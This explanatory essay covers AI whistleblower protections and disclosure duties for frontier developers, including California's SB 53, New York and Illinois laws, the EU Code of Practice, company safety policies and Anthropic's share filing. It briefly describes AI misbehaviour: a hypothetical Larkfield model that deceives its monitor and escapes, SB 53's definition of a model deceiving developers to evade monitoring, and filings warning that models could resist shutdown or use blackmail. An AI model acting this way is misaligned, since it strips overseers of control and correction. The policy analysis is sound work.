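Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose a great deal of money if they didn't sign an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company. This promise, called a *non-disparagement* term, covered even criticism that was true and revealed no secrets, and people who signed couldn't reveal that it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

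Kokotajlo, who later proposed the four transparency measures with Dean Ball, refused, putting at risk an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's earned equity. It also promised to drop the term from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from it, except where the term bound both sides.

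On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which suggests that they didn't yet feel safe. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism, or punish critics by withholding what they have earned.
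2. Give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns with the public too, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the most contentious because it sometimes puts an employee's judgment above the company's confidentiality rules. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the letter, gives an example of how it should work. A company promises to answer concerns within 30 days, but an employee raises one and gets no answer in that time. She then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. Saunders would not defend an employee who ignored a working process and posted the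 company's intellectual property on Twitter.

Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic removed similar non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements and said it wouldn't enforce the old ones. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and AIWI found in January 2026 that no other major AI company had yet published one in full. AIWI has doubts about OpenAI's policy, partly because it is unclear how independent the process is from the company's executives and lawyers.

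### What California protects

The whistleblower provisions of California's *SB 53* bar frontier developers from using contracts to stop employees from making protected reports about dangers, and from punishing employees who make them. Whether a report is protected depends on who the employee is, what they believe and whom they tell.

The new protection applies to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. At Larkfield, the law would cover the researcher who runs the escape exercise. It probably wouldn't cover the forty engineers whose training code the model edits, although they might be the first to see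 something strange. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law also leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. Employees it doesn't cover can still use an older California law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has broken the transparency law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Luskin considers this threshold too high and too hard to prove. The harm doesn't need to have happened yet, but Larkfield's researcher would need some reason beyond the seven steps out of ten to think that an escaped model could do damage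 on that scale.

This part of the law protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Luskin points out that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. An employee who gave the same information to journalists or the public would get no protection from this part of the law.

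Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, and an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The developer must update the employee every month and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except with any director or officer the report accuses.

The rules for court cases favour employees. An employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This matters because motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the dismissal and gave another reason. She denies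 that reason, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

The public will learn little from employees' reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law and, from 2027, the Attorney General will give the legislature and governor only an anonymised yearly summary. The whistleblower provisions also require developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but don't require them to tell staff what their models can do.

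### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. If someone at OpenAI had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned a government agency, Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers dangers to public safety, but only when a government employee reports them. Whistleblower laws for private-sector employees mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and an AI system can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law.

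Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it would not require the danger to involve a minimum number of deaths. According to AIWI, employees could also take their cases to federal court instead of private arbitration and could win double back pay.

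The bill has moved slowly since Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

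If Grassley's bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley is a Republican, but the bill has support from both parties, so it could well survive the change.

Congress might also weaken existing whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so whistleblowers in California could lose its protections, depending on the exact wording of any such proposal.

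Anthropic's employees gained a further protection when the company listed its shares in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It could help an employee who reasonably believed that the company had misled investors about a dangerous model, but not one who thought the company had described the danger accurately and was going ahead regardless.

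### Signed letters and anonymous sources

In 2026, some AI company employees signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and others spoke anonymously to Axios. Outsiders can check different things about the letter than about the anonymous statements.

Readers of a signed letter can check who the signatories are, where they work and whether their jobs would let them know what they claim to know. Readers can also question the signatories and later remind them of what they said. Employees who sign may be risking their careers, which is some evidence that they mean it.

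However, signatures don't show that a claim is true, and joint letters tend to be vague because they can contain only what everyone was willing to sign. For example, chief scientists signed the July statement that companies "could be close" to automating AI research, but their signatures don't make that claim easier to test.

Mills's anonymous sources could be much blunter. They described disagreements inside the companies, where some people think the problem of controlling the models is fixable and others want to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. It seems unlikely that either company would publish these views in a press release.

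Outsiders can check almost nothing that Mills's sources told her, so they have to trust that she confirmed who the sources were and how they knew it. The number of sources, more than two dozen, may also overstate the evidence. If twenty of them heard about the same failed test, they are all reporting one piece of evidence. Readers also can't tell whether the sources represent most of the research staff or a small, worried minority. The accounts are most useful as a guide for people who can demand documents, such as congressional committees.

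A survey by an outside organisation could combine some of the advantages of both. The organisation would confirm that each respondent worked at the company, keep the names secret, and ask for numerical estimates. Suppose 240 of Larkfield's 300 researchers replied, and their median estimate of the chance of an escape was 5%, while the chief executive had publicly said 0.5%. Readers would know that the worry was widespread without knowing who shared it. They wouldn't know which estimate was right, but they could ask the chief executive to explain the difference.

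### Leaks, mistaken alarms and trade secrets

Companies may fear that employees who are free to speak will leak anything. Saunders addresses this by separating trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from the much larger category of confidential information. Internal arguments about safety are confidential, but a rival can't build a model from them. Staff who have a safe and effective way to report a danger also have less reason to call a journalist.

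The channel for employees' warnings has to work. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless it had first refused publicly stated surrender terms. They kept the petition secret and sent it through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, held on to it, and Truman apparently never saw it. Cases like this are the best argument for letting employees go public when a company ignores them, and for sending their reports to someone outside the company from the start.

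Employees can also be wrong. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality and later fired him. Lemoine had published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA, so other researchers could judge the claim, and most rejected it. His mistake did little lasting harm to the public.

The embassy's warning in 1988 may have been a false alarm too. Intelligence officials had dismissed the call as a crank's, according to a Los Angeles Times (1988) commentary, and the aviation agency said the call was unrelated to the bombing. But the embassy was honest in its notice about how little anyone knew, and at worst the notice could make some people change their flights.

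A steady stream of false alarms would be more harmful, and compartmentalization makes that more likely. An employee who sees one frightening log and isn't allowed to ask what the rest of the company knows can easily misread it. Companies that want fewer false alarms should therefore tell their staff more.

The objection that disclosure would expose trade secrets is the easiest to meet, because American law already partly addresses it. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an employee can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend this protection to reports of grave dangers that break no law. Larkfield's researcher could then show an official the training method that worries her without helping the company's rivals copy it.

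## What laws and company policies require now

Suppose Larkfield's leaders privately conclude on 1 March that their next model will be able to escape. No model has hurt anyone yet, nobody outside the company has seen this one, and nobody at the company goes to an official or a journalist. Under the rules of late 2026, Larkfield would have to tell governments a little about this and the public almost nothing.

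The table shows what the main laws would require of Larkfield, assuming it sells shares in the United States, sells AI models in Europe, has signed the European Code of Practice, and is a *large frontier developer* under American state law. Such a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earns more than $500 million a year. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

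| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does the belief of 1 March count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: release report | Release of a new or substantially changed model | Public | Day of release | No |
| State laws: internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | A state office, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Only if it appears in an assessment |
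| California: incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York: incident report | Reasonable belief that an incident has happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois: incident report | Reasonable belief that an incident has happened | Emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | No |
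| State laws: danger to life | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | No |
| EU AI Act: notification | A model passes, or will pass, 10²⁵ calculations | European Commission | Two weeks | No |
| EU Code: safety framework | The company adopts or updates its framework | EU AI Office | Five business days | Yes, as a forecast |
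| EU Code: incident report | A serious incident | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| US securities law: share sale | A fact that matters to investors | Investors | Before the sale | Yes, if it matters to investors |
| US securities law: quarterly report | A material change in the company's risks | Public | 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends | Probably |

### What California counts as an incident

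The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

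Only the last of these can happen without anyone getting hurt or losing property. Suppose a copy of Larkfield's model is found on an outside server in June and has done no damage. Larkfield probably has 15 days to tell the state if the model got there by deceiving the monitor, but it may not have to report the escape at all if the model used a route that nobody was watching.

It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI would have to report the attack on Hugging Face. The agents injured nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so the duty would depend on whether the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

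The 24-hour rule applies only after an incident has happened. A company that was certain its model would kill someone next week would still have no deadline under the rule.

The quarterly summary of internal risks comes closer to covering beliefs. Larkfield would have to summarise any assessment it made of the catastrophic risk from using its own models. But a conclusion its leaders reached in conversation may not count as an assessment, so if Larkfield reports at the end of each quarter, it could leave the belief out of its March summary. The safety committee's formal finding of 30 April would go into the June summary, by which time the model might already have escaped.

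These summaries are exempt from public records law, and California's emergency office must limit access to staff who need to see them. The statute expressly lets the office forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it doesn't mention forwarding the summaries. So if Larkfield did disclose its fear in March, the warning might reach only a few state employees.

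### Frameworks and misleading statements

California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they set capability thresholds, test models, protect model weights and manage the risks of internal use. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The public can therefore learn a company's procedures from its framework, but not necessarily the results of following them.

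A large developer must also comply with its own framework. If Larkfield promised in its framework to announce any dangerous capability within 30 days, the Attorney General could fine the company for staying silent. This turns some voluntary commitments into legal duties, which is an improvement, but it also gives companies a reason to make their promises vague.

The part of SB 53 most relevant to beliefs is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a reporter asks Larkfield's chief executive in March whether the next model could escape. Answering "We have no reason to think so" would probably be illegal, while "No comment" would be legal. A reassuring description of the company's safeguards might be illegal if it implied that the company wasn't worried.

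It is unclear how much this ban would cover in practice. In August, Anthropic's public risk report was more reassuring about the pace of its research than the confidential version, which seems like the kind of discrepancy the ban should prevent. But Anthropic could reply that the public statement gave its best estimate, and the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

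The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

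Lawmakers had some good reasons to focus on incidents, which are easier to verify than beliefs. A law that made companies publish their opinions could also violate the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it probably forced them to speak on controversial subjects. Courts might be more willing to uphold a duty to report test results or to inform a regulator confidentially.

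### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, single out this deadline as a marked departure from California's. Because reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours, a developer can't gain time by delaying its formal determination. However, the belief must be about an incident that has already occurred.

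New York's office can share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies, which California's law doesn't expressly allow. New York also requires a developer to get the office's agreement to report less often than every three months, while California lets it choose any reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office might be able to use this power to make developers report forecasts of dangerous capabilities without a new statute. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

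The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

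The auditor checks whether the company follows the law, not whether its models are safe. But the same section of the law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor can see the unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes, so they could notice if the public version was more reassuring. The audit is probably the best protection in any of the three state laws against a company that tells the public less than it believes, but a developer that misled people in January might not face one until the end of the year.

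All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to say how long it will withhold the information, and only Illinois guarantees that an outsider will see the original.

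### Europe asks for a forecast

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations, or once the developer knows that it will. Regulators therefore learn early that a company is building a large model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

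The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Most of the leading developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories write a safety framework with a series of risk tiers, and they must estimate when their models will reach any tier they haven't reached yet. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

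This is the nearest thing in current law to a duty to disclose what Larkfield came to believe on 1 March. If Larkfield's framework predicted that it would reach the next tier in two years, and its leaders now expect to reach it in six weeks, the framework's forecast is wrong. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have good reason to think that a framework has become inadequate. The deadline for sending an update to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, is weak because the five business days start when the company adopts the update, even if its leaders changed their minds much earlier.

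The public may never see the forecast, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

European incident rules would cover Larkfield's escape more clearly than California's would. Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach can include a model copying its own weights out of the company, and the developer has five days to report it even if nobody has been injured. The developer has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

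But the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it is unclear how much it requires for a model that an American company keeps internal. Developers send the AI Office a full safety report on a model around the time they release it. Europe can impose much larger fines than the American states, up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company's yearly revenue were twice Anthropic's first-half revenue, the maximum fine would be nearly $1 billion.

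### Anthropic's 30 days

Companies have promised some things that the law doesn't require. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has the most detailed rules about when to publish. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covered them as of 30 days before.

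Anthropic also promises a faster warning about unreleased models. It will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from serious misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed. If Larkfield had adopted this rule, its committee's finding on 30 April would have required it to publish an analysis by 30 May, shortly before the escape. None of the state laws would have produced a public warning by then.

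The rule has gaps. It applies to models in use, so a belief about an untrained model doesn't start the 30-day period. The period begins when Anthropic makes a determination, and Anthropic decides when to make one. The rule for unreleased models also omits chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic covers in a separate rule for models it releases, so Larkfield's biological weapons finding would not require a special publication before release.

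Anthropic promises in its policy to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the total risk given rivals' models. That would prevent the company from withholding a high estimate on the grounds that other models are just as dangerous. But the promise concerns the content of risk reports, so readers might have to wait up to six months for the acknowledgement.

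Anthropic may redact a report for reasons that include obeying the law, protecting intellectual property, keeping the public safe and preserving someone's privacy. It will acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Until July, Anthropic promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions.

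Anthropic must get an external review of a report that meets two conditions. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Second, the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions were right. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees with a role in governing the company) can decide that a report meets the second condition. The Trust can also ask for a review when the conditions aren't met.

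Reviewers get the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can't reveal confidential information, but they may criticise the report, the redactions and the company's conduct. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust has to approve them.

The first condition may be harder to meet than it looks. In November, Anthropic declared its research threshold met because of what it expected from future models, but maintained that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it. On a literal reading, the company has no model that has crossed the threshold, so it might not yet be required to get a review. It has sought reviews from METR anyway, and stopping now would look very bad.

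All of this remains voluntary. Anthropic says in the policy that it handles laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance documents, so California can probably enforce the 30-day promise only if Anthropic repeats it in those documents. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, as it did five times between February and July 2026. One of these changes, in May, adjusted the rule on analysing individual models between reports, according to Anthropic's public log. Anthropic does, however, publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

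### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it aims to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information might include test results and plans for reducing the risk.

The promise doesn't depend on a release, so it could cover a model that never leaves the company. But it applies only if Google concludes both that the model is dangerous and that its own safeguards are inadequate. If Google considers its safeguards adequate, it doesn't have to disclose the capability, even though an outsider might have found a fault in them. Google also set no deadline, and it only "aims to" disclose, so it can decide not to tell anyone.

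In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection. The July 2026 version contains no such general promise, though Anthropic says it will share policy recommendations with officials if its models could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that for major deployments it will publish what it tested, what it found and why it decided to deploy, with redactions where necessary. Its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the internal safety group's advice. The framework doesn't commit the company to announce that an unreleased model may have reached the Critical level. To its credit, OpenAI made such an announcement anyway for Astra in August 2026, but it could stay silent about a future model without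 breaking its commitments.

Larkfield could follow any of these three policies without telling the public in March what its leaders believed. Google's policy might lead it to tell a government in April or May, while OpenAI's would let it wait until it released the model.

In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues of the research organisation SaferAI published an evaluation of twelve companies' safety frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Promises to share information with governments and other developers fall under governance. The researchers graded each framework's text against each criterion and combined the grades into a percentage.

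The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so a few careless companies can't account for all the low scores. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or stated what capability would make the company pause development. A company without these thresholds can become much more worried and never reach a point at which it must act or explain itself.

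The percentages depend on how the researchers chose and weighted their criteria, and a good policy document doesn't prove that a company behaves well. A company can also behave better than its framework requires, as OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows. Some scores are also out of date, because Anthropic has completely rewritten its policy. But the study is useful for judging promises, because outsiders can hold a company only to what it wrote.

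### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law sometimes requires companies to disclose what they believe, but they can often stay silent under *Basic v. Levinson*. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the main rule against securities fraud.

This changes when the company sells shares to the public, because it is then liable for material facts it omits from its registration statement, which includes the prospectus. After the sale, it must report material changes in its risks every quarter. If Larkfield had already listed its shares, it might first disclose its belief of 1 March in a May filing.

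Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October discussed existential risk in some detail. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. If AI systems build their successors, they could pass on flaws that are hard to detect or fix, and new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic called releasing a model a judgement call and couldn't guarantee that it would spot every capability it ought to restrict.

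These are important admissions, but readers can learn little about how worried Anthropic is from a list of things that "could" happen. The filing's risk factors also help Anthropic defend itself if something terrible happens and shareholders sue, because it can show that it warned them. Lawyers therefore have a reason to include every danger they can think of, but little reason to say which ones the company takes most seriously.

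Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Anthropic's section lists human extinction alongside chip shortages and the difficulty of keeping good staff. American rules require a short summary when risk factors run past 15 pages, because regulators worried that investors wouldn't read them.

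Risk factors also describe harm to the investor. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm, and could adversely affect our business". That warning is appropriate for shareholders, but people who don't own shares would rather know which model the company is worried about, how that model behaved in tests, and how well the safeguards worked.

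In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and considerably played down the danger. He also reads the filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. If he is right, investors learned that the business depends on the same process that could make the models uncontrollable. David Hsu of the Wharton School made a similar point to CBS News, and called it a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

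Warning investors that something could happen is especially misleading when it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that such things could happen, and in its next two quarterly reports it said that its risks hadn't materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those reports, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic avoided this mistake by citing its hacking incidents in the filing as an example of what autonomous models can do.

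Investors can still learn from risk factors. John Campbell and his colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors used the information. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found in 2020 that when a company changed the wording of its regular reports, its shares tended to do worse in the following months, and that changes to the risk factors were particularly informative. Most investors were slow to notice these changes. Similarly, Anthropic changed a few words about its research threshold in its filings between 26 October and 10 November, and readers could learn more from that change than from most of the 93 pages.

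## Whether requirements should rise as danger nears

The laws of late 2026 would require Larkfield to tell the public about as much in March, when its leaders expect their next model to escape, as in a year when nothing worried them. Several people, including the head of Anthropic, think requirements on developers should increase as their models become more dangerous. Whether they are right depends partly on what the added requirements would be.

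### Five ways a duty can rise

A disclosure duty can become stricter in five ways. The table shows how Larkfield's duty might change in each of these ways as its model improves on the escape exercise.

| What rises | When the model completes four steps | When it completes seven |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The score | The score, the monitor's failures and the date of the next training run |
| Recipients | A state office | Governments, staff, reviewers, rivals and the public |
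| Speed | In the next quarterly report | Before the next training run |
| Precision | "Escape is unlikely" | "We think there is a 5% chance of escape before the end of June" |
| Outside checking | None | A reviewer reruns the exercise and publishes the result |

A company can raise one of these while lowering another. If Larkfield gave the government all its test logs but stopped publishing its scores, officials would learn more but everyone else would learn less. People who disagree about whether a company has become "more transparent" may be looking at different rows.

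### Constant, stepped and continuous duties

A *constant* duty stays the same however capable the model is. A *stepped* duty becomes much stricter when the model reaches a set capability threshold, and a *continuous* duty becomes slightly stricter with every measured gain. Suppose regulators use the escape exercise to decide how often Larkfield must report. Under a continuous rule, Larkfield could have nine days between reports for each step of the exercise that the model can't yet complete.

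| Steps completed | Constant: days between reports | Stepped | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 54 |
| 7 | 90 | 30 | 27 |
| 9 | 90 | 3 | 9 |

A fixed disclosure requirement is the easiest to follow and enforce, but it becomes less effective when progress speeds up. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as in 2025, as METR estimated, one quarterly report now covers about as much progress as two did then.

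European chemicals law has set requirements in steps since 2007. Companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year, and supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. But companies may stop just short of a step. French firms take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many firms have 49. Larkfield could similarly end its exercise after the eighth step.

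A duty that tightens continuously gives developers no threshold to stay just below, but it depends entirely on the measurement used. If lawmakers had tied it to the perplexity score that Pachocki published, it would hardly have tightened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Outsiders also can't easily take their own measurements. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

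The best approach is probably to give every frontier developer a constant minimum duty and add a few steps, as danger nears, at which it must tell the public and governments more. Steps suit the public and governments because everyone can see whether the company has complied. Reviewers who work inside the company can watch the measurements arrive, so continuous disclosure suits them.

### Why more danger calls for more disclosure

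A 1% chance of escape matters much more if the escaped model could shut down hospitals than if it could only send spam. People also have less time to respond as the danger gets closer. A quarterly report is soon enough for a model that will take two years to build, but it could come too late for Larkfield's training run, which starts in three weeks.

Companies also have more to lose by disclosing what they find. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, according to KTVU, and investors paid that largely because of what they expect its future models to do. A finding that delays one of those models now costs far more than it would have cost a small research company.

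The strongest models may also never leave the company. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. That may well be the careful choice, but a model that stays inside the company never triggers a public release report.

One practical objection to raising the requirements is that the staff who understand a dangerous model best would have to write about it just when the company needs them to fix it. So as danger nears, lawmakers should require fast notice and outside review before they require longer reports. A two-page notice and a reviewer with access to the logs would take less of the safety team's time than a report as long as Anthropic's usually are.

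Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason not to wait for danger to rise before imposing requirements. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. Governments could reverse a failure of hardware monitoring, for example, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model is "almost impossible" to reverse. Nobody knows how to identify these points of no return in advance, because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A duty that begins at a recognizable threshold might therefore begin too late.

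Barnett wants governments to require reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips now, along with protection for whistleblowers. Governments could add outside audits, staff interviews and permanent inspectors. He also suggests that the United States and China share information about their progress, so each can tell when the other is approaching something dangerous.

He thinks these measures would cost relatively little, although *The Closing Window* gives no estimate. Amodei disagrees with the larger purpose, since he considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. But reporting would be useful even to a government that never intends to halt development. Barnett admits that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk, so officials could receive many reports and still not know when to act.

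His argument supports a high minimum from the start more than a steep rise later. A government can do both by requiring basic reports from every frontier developer now and asking for faster notice from any developer whose model has completed seven steps.

### Why companies might publish less

There is also a case for publishing less as models become more dangerous. Attackers, thieves and rivals gain more from the details, whereas a government can act on them in secret. On this view, a company close to developing a dangerous capability should tell officials nearly everything and the public very little.

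Amodei models evaluators inside AI companies on bank supervisors. In the United States, bank examiners read a bank's internal records and keep their findings confidential, partly because news that a bank is weak could cause a run on it. Barnett models evaluators on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants and publishes most of their reports, though it withholds security details. Evaluators could have the same access under either system, but the public would learn much more under the nuclear one.

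Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 shows what can go wrong when only officials know about a problem. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had seen many of its weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them in time, and because the findings were secret, nobody outside could press them to act. Publishing the findings might have started the run sooner, which is a fair defence of the secrecy. But the nuclear system is the better precedent for loss of control, because people who hear that a model might escape don't make the escape more likely, whereas depositors who hear that a bank is weak can make it fail.

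A company can avoid most of the conflict between openness and secrecy by disclosing different things to different recipients. As the danger grows, it should share more of everything with governments and reviewers, and tell the public more about the danger itself, even if it withholds more about its methods.

Two conflicts remain. First, the public sometimes needs a fact that the company has reason to keep secret. For example, a company's rate of progress helps the public judge how worried to be, but it also shows rivals how far behind they are. The company can round such a figure or publish it a few weeks late. Second, the government that receives the details may tell the company to keep quiet, so a confidential briefing should never replace the public notice.

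### When silence is bad news

If the public always assumed the worst about silent companies, there might be little need for a disclosure law. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained how this could work, through the same process that would expose the developer with the worst monitor. Suppose every company has tested its models and found a risk of disaster between 0 and 10%, with every figure in that range equally likely. If none published, people would assume 5% for each, so every company below 5% would publish to look safer. The silent companies would then average 7.5%, so those below 7.5% would publish too. This would repeat until only a company at 10% had nothing to gain by publishing.

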